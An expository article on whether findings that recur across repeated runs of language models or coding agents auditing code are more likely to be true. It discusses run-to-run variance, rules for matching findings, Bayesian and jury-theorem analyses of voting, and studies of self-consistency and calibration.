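# Recurrence across runs as evidence that an AI-generated finding is true

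## What does it mean for a finding to recur?

Software developers, security teams and auditors use language models to look for faults in code. The model reads the code, or an agent (a program in which the model can also open files and run searches) explores it. The output is a list of claims, such as that a function lets one user read another's records or that a loop runs past the end of an array. The list changes from one attempt to the next even when the code and the instructions stay the same. Repetition is therefore a possible test of truth, since a claim that appears in many attempts might be more likely to be true, and a claim that appears once might be safe to ignore.

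*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), by the security company Semgrep, shows how much findings can change between runs. Semgrep gave an AI coding agent the same prompt three times on each of three open-source web applications. The prompt asked for insecure direct object references, vulnerabilities that let a user reach somebody else's record by changing an identifier in a request. On one application, of about 60,000 lines, the three runs returned 3, 6 and 11 distinct findings, and the lists only partly overlapped. Semgrep did not report how many of these findings were real. In its main experiment, however, a single run of Anthropic's Claude Code on the same application reported ten such vulnerabilities, and Semgrep's reviewers judged all ten real. This suggests that the shortest list was short because the agent missed at least seven real vulnerabilities.

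### Why runs differ

A run is one complete pass of a model or agent over an input, and repeated runs use the same input and instructions. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. The model computes the next set of probabilities from the text so far, including the token just drawn, so one different draw can change everything after it.

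In an agent, the effect extends to the evidence, because the text includes the commands that fetch it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes one such divergence between two runs of the same agent on a repair task in Django, a web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens, but at the 94th, one went on to look for a particular class and the other to look through the source code. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and fixed the fault. This happened at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Small differences in how servers round and batch their arithmetic can still change which token that is when two are almost equally likely.

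An early choice can determine which files a fault-finding agent opens. On another of Semgrep's applications, the first run found a vulnerability in the code that handles users, while later runs concentrated on the modules for events and notes. An agent will usually miss a fault in a file it never reads, even an obvious one. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 100 tasks that four models each attempted ten times, reports that the first search query largely determined the path that followed. Tasks with more steps also produced more distinct sequences of actions, with a rank correlation of 0.51. Runs diverged by the second step in about half of the tasks for Llama, but in only 4 to 6 percent for Claude and GPT-5.

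*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing, gives a simple upper bound on the probability that two runs make all the same decisions, and the bound shrinks as runs get longer. If a run contains *L* sampled decisions, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way twice, then two runs agree on every decision with a probability of at most κ^*L*. If κ is 0.99 and *L* is 500, the bound is about 0.7 percent. Few users need agreement on every decision, though. Two runs can take different routes to the same fault, so their lists of findings can agree much better than their transcripts.

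Semgrep believed that runs differ because agents retrieve details less accurately from very long contexts ("context rot") and lose more detail when they summarise earlier work to save space ("compaction"). A file path kept in one run may be lost in the next. Semgrep gave one example in support. These effects could plausibly amplify differences between runs, but something must first make the runs differ, since summarising the same text in exactly the same way would lose the same details each time.

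Findings still vary between runs when the agent doesn't choose what it reads. The scanner in *The History Is the Detector* (2026) first makes a fixed list of suspicious places in the code, and a model then judges each one. In ten runs over the same 8,115 places, 93.1 percent received the same verdict every time. The model judged places from the same file in small batches. When its verdict on one place changed, its verdicts on the others in that batch tended to change too (a correlation of 0.71), but there was essentially no correlation between batches. A single shift in reasoning can therefore add or remove several findings at once.

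### Counting findings

A finding is one claim in the output that a specific fault exists, such as "the download function lets a request read any file on the server." A claim like "file handling looks risky" is too vague to count. The table below uses invented data to show five runs over a small web application. Each cell gives the line number the run cited, and a dash means the run did not report the finding. SQL injection means the program executes a user's input as a database command, and path traversal means a request can reach files outside the permitted folder.

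| Finding | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Recurrence | Real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. SQL injection, search.py | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 5 | yes |
| B. Path traversal, files.py | 112 | – | 118 | 121 | – | 3 | yes |
| C. Missing ownership check, notes.py | – | 60 | – | – | – | 1 | yes |
| D. SQL injection, notes.py | – | – | – | 67 | 67 | 2 | yes |
| E. SQL injection, log.py | 22 | 22 | 22 | – | 22 | 4 | no |
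| F. Missing ownership check, page.py | – | – | 15 | – | – | 1 | no |

Recurrence is the number of runs, *k* out of *n*, in which the same finding appears, so B has a recurrence of three out of five. C and F are one-off findings, meaning each appears in exactly one run. The union is the list of every distinct finding from any run, here all six. A vote threshold is the minimum recurrence a finding needs to stay on the list. With a threshold of three, a simple majority, the list shrinks to A, B and E.

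A list's precision is the share of its findings that are true, and its recall is the share of the real faults that it contains. Suppose the application has five real faults, A to D and one that no run reported. Run 1 reports A, B and E, of which only A and B are real, so its precision is 67 percent (two of three) and its recall is 40 percent (two of five).

Outside an invented example, nobody can fill in the last column completely. Researchers score a system against a reference set, a list of faults that they treat as the real ones, and the result depends on how complete that list is. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 code repositories fixed over 18 months. In its main comparison, agents audited all 20 repositories a few files at a time, and none had a precision above 8.1 percent. But when a panel of other models examined a sample of the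 findings that matched nothing in the reference set, it judged 84 percent of them to be real bugs, and a human grader mostly agreed. Precision was low mainly because the agents found bugs that the maintainers had not fixed.

### When are two findings the same?

The recurrence column is correct only if run 1's finding at line 112 and run 3's finding at line 118 concern the same fault. Each run generates its descriptions afresh, so the wording and line numbers can differ even when the fault is the same. A matching rule is the test that decides whether findings from two runs count as the same finding. Without one, the three partly overlapping lists of 3, 6 and 11 in Semgrep's headline result could hold anything from 12 to 19 distinct findings. Matching also matters in practice because, as Semgrep points out, tracking systems often treat a vulnerability that is missing from the latest scan as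 fixed, then open a second ticket when a later scan finds it again.

The strictest rule in common use counts findings as the same only if they share a vulnerability type, file and line. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* for repeated scans of small JavaScript projects, and they warn that a different choice would change their percentages. In the invented table, the rule splits B into three one-off findings because each of three runs cited a different step of the same fault. The program reads the file name at line 112, joins it to a folder path at line 118 and opens the file at line 121. The split increases the union from six entries to eight and the number of one-off findings from two to five. A majority vote now keeps only A and E, and drops B even though it is a real fault that most of the runs reported.

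*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin et al., 2026), a study of security firmware, used a looser test, in which two findings match if they are in the same file and within ten lines of each other. This correctly groups the reports of B, whose three line numbers span only nine lines. But it also merges C and D, two faults seven lines apart in notes.py that need different fixes. The merged entry has a recurrence of three and passes a majority vote, although only one run reported C and only two reported D. If the final list keeps only one description, a developer who fixes the fault it describes will leave the other in place. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can merge distinct bugs in one function and can split one bug that different runs report at different locations.

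Both rules compare positions, but the question is whether the findings share a cause. Paina and colleagues asked a language model whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also resolve the other. A judge that answers correctly keeps B together and C and D apart. On a test set with 67 expert-validated matches, an average of 98.8 percent of the pairs their judge declared the same were the same, and it found 97.6 percent of the true matches, averaged over five trials. All its errors were on pairs where the right answer was debatable. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for code review, has a model decide whether a review comment identifies a known issue, and its model judges agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

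Using a judge can be expensive. Paina and colleagues spent $1,007 merging the findings from ten runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which took 180,287 comparisons and reduced 27,737 findings to 7,472 distinct ones. The runs themselves had cost about $15 each, so merging the findings cost more than six times as much as producing them. Another difficulty is that two findings that both match a third may not match each other. If a sixth run produced a single report covering both faults in notes.py, the judge might match it to both C and D. A procedure that groups everything linked by a match, as theirs does, would then merge C with D, even though they report different faults.

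Some systems combine fixed rules with a language model's judgment. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models for code review, automatically matches a model's finding to a known fault if the two are in the same file, within five lines of each other and of compatible types. This settles about 70 percent of cases, and a language model decides the unclear ones.

The matching rule can also bias a comparison. Tal and colleagues applied their strict rule to findings outside their reference set, which came from Snyk's own scanner, but matched findings to the reference set by vulnerability type alone. If a model reports the same fault at line 112 in one run and line 118 in the next, that counts as one recurring finding when the fault is in the reference set but as two one-off findings otherwise. They found that reference-set findings recurred far more reliably than the others, and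 some of that gap may come from the difference in rules.

### Two uses of repetition

Once a matching rule is in place, a reviewer who wants to miss fewer faults can take the union of repeated runs, since each run may reach code that the others passed over. A reviewer with too many reports to check can instead set a vote threshold, keeping only findings that recur in enough runs, in the hope that false findings recur less often than true ones. Paina and colleagues tried both methods against their reference set. The union of five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 raised recall from an average of 15.9 percent for one run to 26.7 percent. Keeping only the findings that all ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna reported raised precision from 7.0 to 10.5 percent.

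A single list drawn from the same set of runs cannot have both gains. As the threshold rises from one to five in the invented table, recall goes from 80 percent to 60, 40, 20 and 20. It can only fall or stay level, because a higher threshold never adds a finding. Precision goes from 67 percent to 75, 67, 50 and 100. It rises when the share of false findings is higher among those removed than in the list they are removed from. Raising the threshold to two improves precision because one of the two findings removed, F, was false, compared with two of the six in the union. At a threshold of four, the list holds only A and E. E is false, but it remains because four runs reported it, while three of the four real faults that the runs found have been removed.

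## When can recurrence separate true findings from false ones?

Whether a vote threshold does more good than harm depends on each finding's detection probability, the chance that the finding appears in a single run. A false finding can have as high a detection probability as a true one. If a model mistakes the same harmless line for an SQL injection in nine runs out of ten, that false finding has a detection probability of 0.9, the same as a real bug reported equally often.

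### Bayes' rule for a repeated finding

In the simplest case, every true finding has the detection probability *t*, every false one has the detection probability *f*, and no run influences another. If a finding appears in *k* of *n* runs, Bayes' rule updates the odds that it is true by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that count if the finding is true divided by the probability of that count if it is false.

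odds after = odds before × (*t* / *f*)^*k* × ((1 − *t*) / (1 − *f*))^(*n* − *k*)

The starting odds are the ratio of true to false findings among all those the model might report on this code. Each appearance of a finding multiplies its odds by *t*/*f*, and each absence by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). If *t* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.2, an appearance triples the odds and an absence halves them. After eight runs, the odds are about five times better than at the start for a finding that appeared in four runs, slightly worse for one that appeared in three, and about 43 times worse for one that appeared only once.

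If *t* and *f* are equal, both ratios are 1, and even a recurrence of eight out of eight leaves the odds unchanged. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same result for any check that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Such a check has a likelihood ratio of 1, and stacking more of them adds nothing. If *f* is greater than *t*, recurrence is evidence against a finding. The intuition that a claim must be right because eight runs made it therefore depends on *f* being small. Researchers can measure *f* only where they have a separate way of telling which findings are true.

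### A worked example

Real findings vary in detection probability. Suppose a model could produce 50 different findings on a program. Three are easy real bugs, each with a detection probability of 0.9, and five are deep real bugs, each with a detection probability of 0.05. The other 42 are false. Two of these are systematic errors, each with a probability of 0.9, and 40 are passing errors, each with a probability of 0.05. The table shows how many of each kind a reviewer should expect on the final list after one run and after eight.

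| List | Easy bugs (of 3) | Deep bugs (of 5) | Systematic errors (of 2) | Passing errors (of 40) | All true | All false | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 2.70 | 0.25 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.95 | 3.80 | 44% |
| Union of eight runs | 3.00 | 1.68 | 2.00 | 13.46 | 4.68 | 15.46 | 23% |
| Threshold of 2 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 3.29 | 4.29 | 43% |
| Threshold of 3 | 3.00 | 0.03 | 2.00 | 0.23 | 3.03 | 2.23 | 58% |
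| Threshold of 5 | 2.98 | 0.00 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 2.98 | 1.99 | 60% |
| Threshold of 8 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.86 | 60% |

Voting removes the passing errors, but the deep bugs disappear with them. A threshold of three cuts the passing errors from more than 13 to less than one and raises precision well above that of a single run. Precision then levels off at 60 percent, because the list holds three easy bugs for every two systematic errors and a higher threshold removes both at the same rate. Requiring all eight runs to agree loses more than half of the easy bugs without improving precision.

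From the same figures, the probability that a finding is true is 11 or 12 percent if one, two or three runs report it, about 40 percent if four do, and 60 percent if five to eight do. In this example, then, a second run reporting the same finding gives almost no further reason to believe it. Recurrence separates the findings the model reports often from those it reports rarely, but within either group it does not separate true from false.

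### What more runs measure

More runs sort findings by detection probability more accurately. For a finding with a detection probability of 0.9, the share of runs that report it has a standard error of about 0.11 with eight runs and about 0.01 with 800. But detection probability measures how readily the model makes a claim when it reads the code, not whether the claim is true of the code. With unlimited runs, a reviewer would know exactly which five findings have a detection probability of 0.9 and which 45 have 0.05. Each of the five would still have a 60 percent probability of being true, and each of the 45 an 11 percent probability.

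Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove a general version of this limit. In their model, AI agents vote to approve or reject a proposal, and a shared random factor pushes all their votes on that proposal in the same direction. As the number of votes grows, the share of approvals settles on a fixed value for each proposal, and the full record of votes contains no information about quality beyond that value. Because good and bad proposals can settle on the same value, even the best rule for combining votes keeps a positive error rate.

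More runs help when the detection probabilities differ. Suppose the model reported each deep bug with a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.05. After 80 runs, a threshold of ten would keep on average 4.9 of the five deep bugs and only 0.3 of the 40 passing errors, for a precision of about 78 percent. With the original 0.05, no threshold or number of runs could separate the deep bugs from the passing errors. The two systematic errors would be kept in either case.

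The highest possible recurrence isn't always the best evidence. Li and Hai give an example with nine voters in which unanimous approval is weaker evidence of quality than approval by eight. This can happen when errors on bad proposals are more strongly correlated than errors on good ones, so that unanimity is more typical of a shared mistake. Philosophers of science have discussed the same problem with laboratory instruments. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann modelled repeated measurements with an instrument that may be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* objects that their model leaves out systematic bias and the random error that should make even a reliable instrument's reports vary occasionally. As a result, a long series of agreeing reports from one instrument never looks too good to be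 true in their model.

Even when every probability is known, the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the worked example, the odds that a one-off finding is true are 1 to 8, so it is worth checking if missing a real bug would be more than eight times as bad as investigating a false report. On four yes-or-no tasks, one of them code review, Li and Hai found that setting the threshold by how bad each mistake is, instead of always using a majority, reduced the average loss by about 13 percent. Also accounting for correlation between the voters brought the total reduction to about 16 percent.

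### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting agreement in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. An odd number of people choose by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. If each person is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and each is right or wrong independently of the others, then the majority's probability of being right rises toward 1 as the group grows. When *p* is 0.6, the majority is right 65 percent of the time in a group of 3, about 75 percent in a group of 11, and about 98 percent in a group of 101. When *p* is 0.4, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows, and in a group of 101 it is right only 2 percent of the time.

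Separate runs of a model don't meet the independence condition just because no run sees another's output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because of common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of looking at the problem. Runs of one model share their training, their instructions and the code they are given.

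Runs become independent again if we hold their common causes fixed by considering only this model reading this piece of code, but the competence condition then tends to fail. A model that is right more often than not across all code may be wrong nine times out of ten about one misleading function. The philosopher Franz Dietrich pointed out in 2008 that fixing more of the circumstances to make votes independent also makes it more likely that some of those circumstances mislead most voters.

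Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed a small Llama model's answers to 500 mathematics problems, with 256 attempts per problem in each of five sessions. Across all the problems, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.40, because some problems were easy for the model and others hard. After controlling for the problem, the correlation was about 0.0007. The attempts at each problem were therefore almost perfectly independent, but for many problems the distribution they were drawn from favoured a wrong answer.

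The correlation across cases limits what a vote can achieve. In Li and Hai's model, if each voter is right with probability *p* and the voters' underlying judgments have a correlation of *ρ*, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With *p* at 0.8 and *ρ* at 0.6, the error rate falls from 20 percent for one voter to about 14 percent for infinitely many. As *ρ* approaches 1, the vote becomes no better than a single run.

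Li and Hai then measured these correlations. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject each item in the four tasks. The code-review items were 357 short programs, of which 157 contained a planted fault that made an official test fail. When they sampled one model several times, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples barely reduced the loss. The correlation between pairs of open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6. The models gave one-word verdicts, which probably vary less than the work of an agent that chooses its own path through a repository. Repeating a long agentic run may therefore help more than these figures suggest.

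Using different models helps only partly, because they often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that the errors of a nine-model panel were so correlated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Weaker models may explain part of that shortfall, since their votes counted as much as the best model's.

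Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace Condorcet's conditions with weaker, more defensible ones, and prove that under these conditions large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. The main condition is that voters' competence is high more often than it is low. For example, cases in which each voter has a 90 percent chance of being right are at least as common as cases in which each has a 10 percent chance.

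The worked example satisfies this premise if reporting a finding counts as a vote that it is true and not reporting it counts as a vote that it is false. A single run then classifies 82 percent of the 50 possible findings correctly, and a majority vote of eight runs raises this to 86 percent. But 40 of the majority's 43 correct classifications only reject passing errors. The majority still misses all five deep bugs, and two of the five findings it keeps are false.

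### When more votes lower accuracy

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that accuracy can fall as the number of votes grows. They asked GPT-3.5 each multiple-choice question many times and took the most frequent answer. On 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy rose with the first extra votes, then fell as the number of votes increased to 1,000.

The cause is a mixture of easy and hard questions. Chen and colleagues call a question easy if the model gives the correct answer more often than any other, and hard if some wrong answer is more frequent. On one of their easy questions, the model gave the correct answer 67 percent of the time, so a vote over enough calls will almost always return it. On a hard one, it gave the correct answer 34 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer 56 percent of the time, so a vote over many calls will almost never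 return the correct answer, even though a single call does about a third of the time.

Total accuracy can rise before it falls because accuracy on easy questions approaches its limit faster than accuracy on hard ones. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and 60 percent of the questions are easy, meaning a single call answers them correctly 85 percent of the time. The rest are hard, and a single call answers them correctly 40 percent of the time. One call gives a total accuracy of 67 percent. Five calls give 71 percent, because accuracy on the easy questions rises faster than accuracy on the hard ones falls. By 101 calls, nearly all the easy questions are answered correctly and nearly all the hard ones incorrectly, so total accuracy is down to 61 percent.

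The experiments used one model, now old, and questions with a handful of possible answers, but the arithmetic does not depend on the model. Bay and Yearick extend it to questions with any number of answers. As attempts accumulate, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. In their data, at least one of 256 attempts was correct on 88 percent of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45 percent. The model gave the correct answer in more than half of its attempts on only 20 percent of the problems, so on most of the problems where the vote succeeded, the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered.

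Even when the correct answer is the most common one, identifying it takes many votes if its lead is narrow. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of votes needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

Voting can also hurt when a model judges work instead of producing it, which is closer to auditing. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) asked models to grade solutions to simple equations, including solutions that took valid but unusual steps or contained errors. On the unusual set, GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly 76.3 percent of the time with one deterministic response, but only 32.0 percent of the time with a majority vote of seven samples. The samples also used a higher temperature,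 so the vote may not account for the whole drop. For error-free unusual solutions, however, the model's accuracy in reporting that no step was wrong rose from 24.7 to 95.8 percent with the vote.

### Silence is not a vote

Jury theorems assume that each voter picks exactly one of two alternatives, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists among Condorcet's conditions. But a run that searches for bugs reports some findings and doesn't mention the rest of the code. If a function isn't mentioned, a reader can't tell whether the agent examined it and judged it safe, which would be a vote against a bug there, or whether the agent skipped the file or lost the detail while summarising its notes.

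Counting an absence as a "no" can reverse the conclusion. If Condorcet's conditions hold and both answers are equally likely at the start, the probability that a majority is right depends only on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this probability as 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)^*d*), where *q* is 1 − *p* and *d* is the margin. When *p* is 0.7, an 8–6 majority and a 2–0 majority each have a 0.845 probability of being right. The formula is the Bayesian one with *t* equal to *p* and *f* equal to *q*, so each absence cancels one appearance.

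When a bug is hard to find, its absence from a run is much weaker evidence against it. Suppose a run has a 0.05 probability of reporting a deep bug and a 0.002 probability of making a particular false claim about the same code. One appearance multiplies the odds that the finding is true by 25, while one absence multiplies them by about 0.95. A finding that appears in one run out of eight is therefore supported, with its odds raised about 18-fold. A reviewer who treated the eight runs as jurors with a *p* of 0.7 would instead lower the odds by a factor of about 160. The finding may still be improbable, since a program has few bugs and many false claims can be made about it, but the seven runs that didn't report it are hardly any evidence against it.

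Ecologists face this problem in wildlife surveys, because a species that nobody saw at a site may be absent or may have gone unnoticed. *Modeling complex species-environment relationships through spatially-varying coefficient occupancy models* (2023) describes how they visit each site several times and estimate the chance of seeing the species on one visit separately from the chance that it lives there. If each visit has probability *p* of detecting a species that is present, and the visits are independent, the probability that all *K* visits miss it is (1 − *p*)^*K*.

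By the same formula, eight runs have a 66 percent chance of missing any given deep bug in the worked example, and bringing that chance below 5 percent would take 59 runs. If a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a module contains such a bug, eight runs that don't report it should lower the estimate only to about 7 percent. For an easy bug with a detection probability of 0.9, eight such runs come close to ruling it out. A clean report is therefore good evidence only against the kinds of bug that the model usually finds.

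The standard ecological model also assumes that nobody reports a species that isn't there, so one sighting is enough to show that the species is present. This assumption fails for language models, which do report bugs that don't exist. A reviewer can get real negative votes by asking the model for a verdict on each candidate, as Li and Hai did with their programs and as the scanner in *The History Is the Detector* does with its fixed list of suspicious places. A "no" then means the model considered the code and rejected the claim, although a model that misinterprets the code may give the same wrong verdict each time.

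## What do studies of answer voting and calibration show?

Researchers first used repeated runs to improve language models' accuracy on questions with one correct answer, such as arithmetic problems. Because they know the correct answers, they can measure how often the answers that runs agree on are correct, which is hard to do for bugs in real software.

### Self-consistency

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which means sampling several answers to one question and keeping the most frequent. The user shows the model a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). The software then samples many responses, instead of generating a single one from the most likely tokens, and counts their final answers, ignoring the reasoning.

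In one test question, a cyclist stops 20 miles into a 60-mile trip and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model chose the most likely token at every step, it failed to subtract the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, by different methods. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

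Voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. A version of GPT-3 improved from 60.1 to 78.0 percent, but UL2, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1 to 7.3 percent. These models are long obsolete, and current ones solve far harder problems in one attempt.

In the same experiments, the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy, so Wang and colleagues suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain. But agreement on an answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning behind it is correct. When the model was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous US city called Albany, two sampled responses correctly said no, but one supported this with slightly wrong population figures. Runs that report the same bug can likewise explain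 it incorrectly.

### Agreement as a confidence score

To use agreement as a confidence score, a reader needs to know its calibration, which is how closely each score matches the share of claims with that score that are true. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80 percent of claims scored 0.8 are true.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, extended the idea from short answers to free text. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, then sampled 20 more passages on each topic. In the most accurate version of their method, ChatGPT judges whether each of the 20 supports a given sentence from the original passage. The sentence's score is the fraction judged not to support it, including passages that don't mention the matter.

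Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences in the original passages and found errors in 73 percent. Manakul and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the accurate sentences above the others, using roughly the average precision over all possible thresholds. A random order would score 27, GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 54, and SelfCheckGPT scored 67. Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the score to 73, so one short, reliable source was more useful than 20 repetitions. Increasing the number of samples from four to 20 raised the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.76 to 0.78.

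Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed the problem that two answers can use different words for the same thing. Their method samples ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do when the question asks for that capital. A language model makes this judgment. The method then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

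semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

In the simpler version of the method, *p*(*c*) is the share of sampled answers in group *c*. With ten answers, the entropy is 0 if they all mean the same thing, 0.64 if they split into groups of eight, one and one, and 2.30 if they all differ in meaning.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one with an average probability of 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. Entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping answers by meaning, scored 0.69, so the matching rule made a large difference. The grouping was sometimes wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

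Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect only errors that change from sample to sample. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of 0, the same as a model that is always right.

They adapted the method to longer texts using 150 factual claims extracted from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. A model turned each claim into questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also avoids counting an omission as disagreement, because every new answer has to address the claim. A regenerated biography might leave the claim out, for example by describing the person's family where the first version described their profession. For a path traversal finding, the equivalent would be to ask repeatedly how the download function restricts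 file paths, instead of waiting to see whether another full run mentions the finding.

*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of turning agreement between samples into a confidence score, using eight models, nine sets of reasoning questions and 40 samples per question. The first is the share of samples that give the most common answer. The second is the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. The third is based on entropy, rescaled so that a higher score means more agreement. The table shows how the underlying quantities differ for some invented sets of ten answers.

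| Sizes of the answer groups | Share of top answer | Gap between top two | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.50 |

The top answer has half of the samples in both of the last two rows. In the 5–5 split it is tied with another answer, while in the last row it has five times as many votes as any other answer. The gap is therefore larger in the last row. The entropy is also higher there because the other answers are scattered, and higher entropy is interpreted as more uncertainty. None of the three scores was best for every model, although the gap performed consistently well.

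Lyu and colleagues evaluated the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a confidence of 50 percent on every question gives 0.25. For GPT-4, the three agreement scores had Brier scores between 0.114 and 0.119, compared with 0.154 when the model described its confidence in words and 0.181 when it gave a percentage. For GPT-3.5, the agreement scores had Brier scores between 0.205 and 0.221, while stated confidence had a Brier score of about 0.27, worse than a constant confidence of 50 percent.

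Three to five samples were enough for a clear improvement, and the gains usually levelled off after 15 to 20. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar but less consistent benefit. Going from 5 to 20 samples lowered the Brier score of Qwen3-8B in all seven comparisons, but for another model it raised the score in two of the seven.

### Scoring the claims in a long answer

A list of findings is more like a long answer with many claims than the answer to an arithmetic problem. In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) counted support for each claim separately. Their method samples 50 answers, splits them into sentences or list items, and groups those that match. It then removes the groups below a vote threshold and merges the rest into one answer. For list questions, they chose the threshold by testing different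 values on questions with known answers.

Their results on QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, come closest to an audit. The table gives the figures for ChatGPT, with precision and recall in percent.

| Method | Items in the list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 5.2 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| One sample, minus items below the threshold | 3.6 | 24.2 | 12.5 |
| All items above the threshold in 50 samples | 7.1 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
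| As many distinct items, chosen at random from the 50 samples | 7.1 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| Items supported by a retrieved Wikipedia passage | 40.8 | 13.4 | 29.8 |
| Every correct item in any of the 50 samples | – | – | 40.1 |

Recurrence was informative here, since frequent items were almost twice as likely to be correct as items picked at random from the union. Taking frequent items from all 50 samples also gave better precision and recall than using one sample. But more than three quarters of the items that passed the threshold were wrong, and the threshold removed about half of the correct items in the samples.

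Checking each item against Wikipedia kept more of the correct items but also many more wrong ones. The check was lenient, because an item passed if just one of five passages supported it. Thirukovalluru and colleagues propose accepting claims with strong support across samples and verifying the rare ones separately, because consistency cannot show whether those are true.

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into claims. It then produces five alternative answers at a temperature of 1.0 and counts how many contain each claim. This count is the claim's frequency score, and GPT-4's stated confidence breaks ties. The method removes every claim that scores below a threshold and merges the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto use a small set of labelled answers to choose the threshold.

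To set the threshold, Mohri and Hashimoto label the claims in a set of example answers by hand and find, for each answer, the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. If there are 25 answers and the goal is that 80 percent of future answers contain no false claims, they sort the 25 thresholds and use the 21st lowest. The threshold needed for a new answer from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 26 positions relative to the 25 sorted thresholds, so the chance that the 21st lowest is high enough is at least 21 in 26, or about 81 percent.

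Removing about half of the claims from short biographies raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80 percent. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised this share by roughly 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing about a tenth of the claims produced a similar increase. Each test used only 50 questions.

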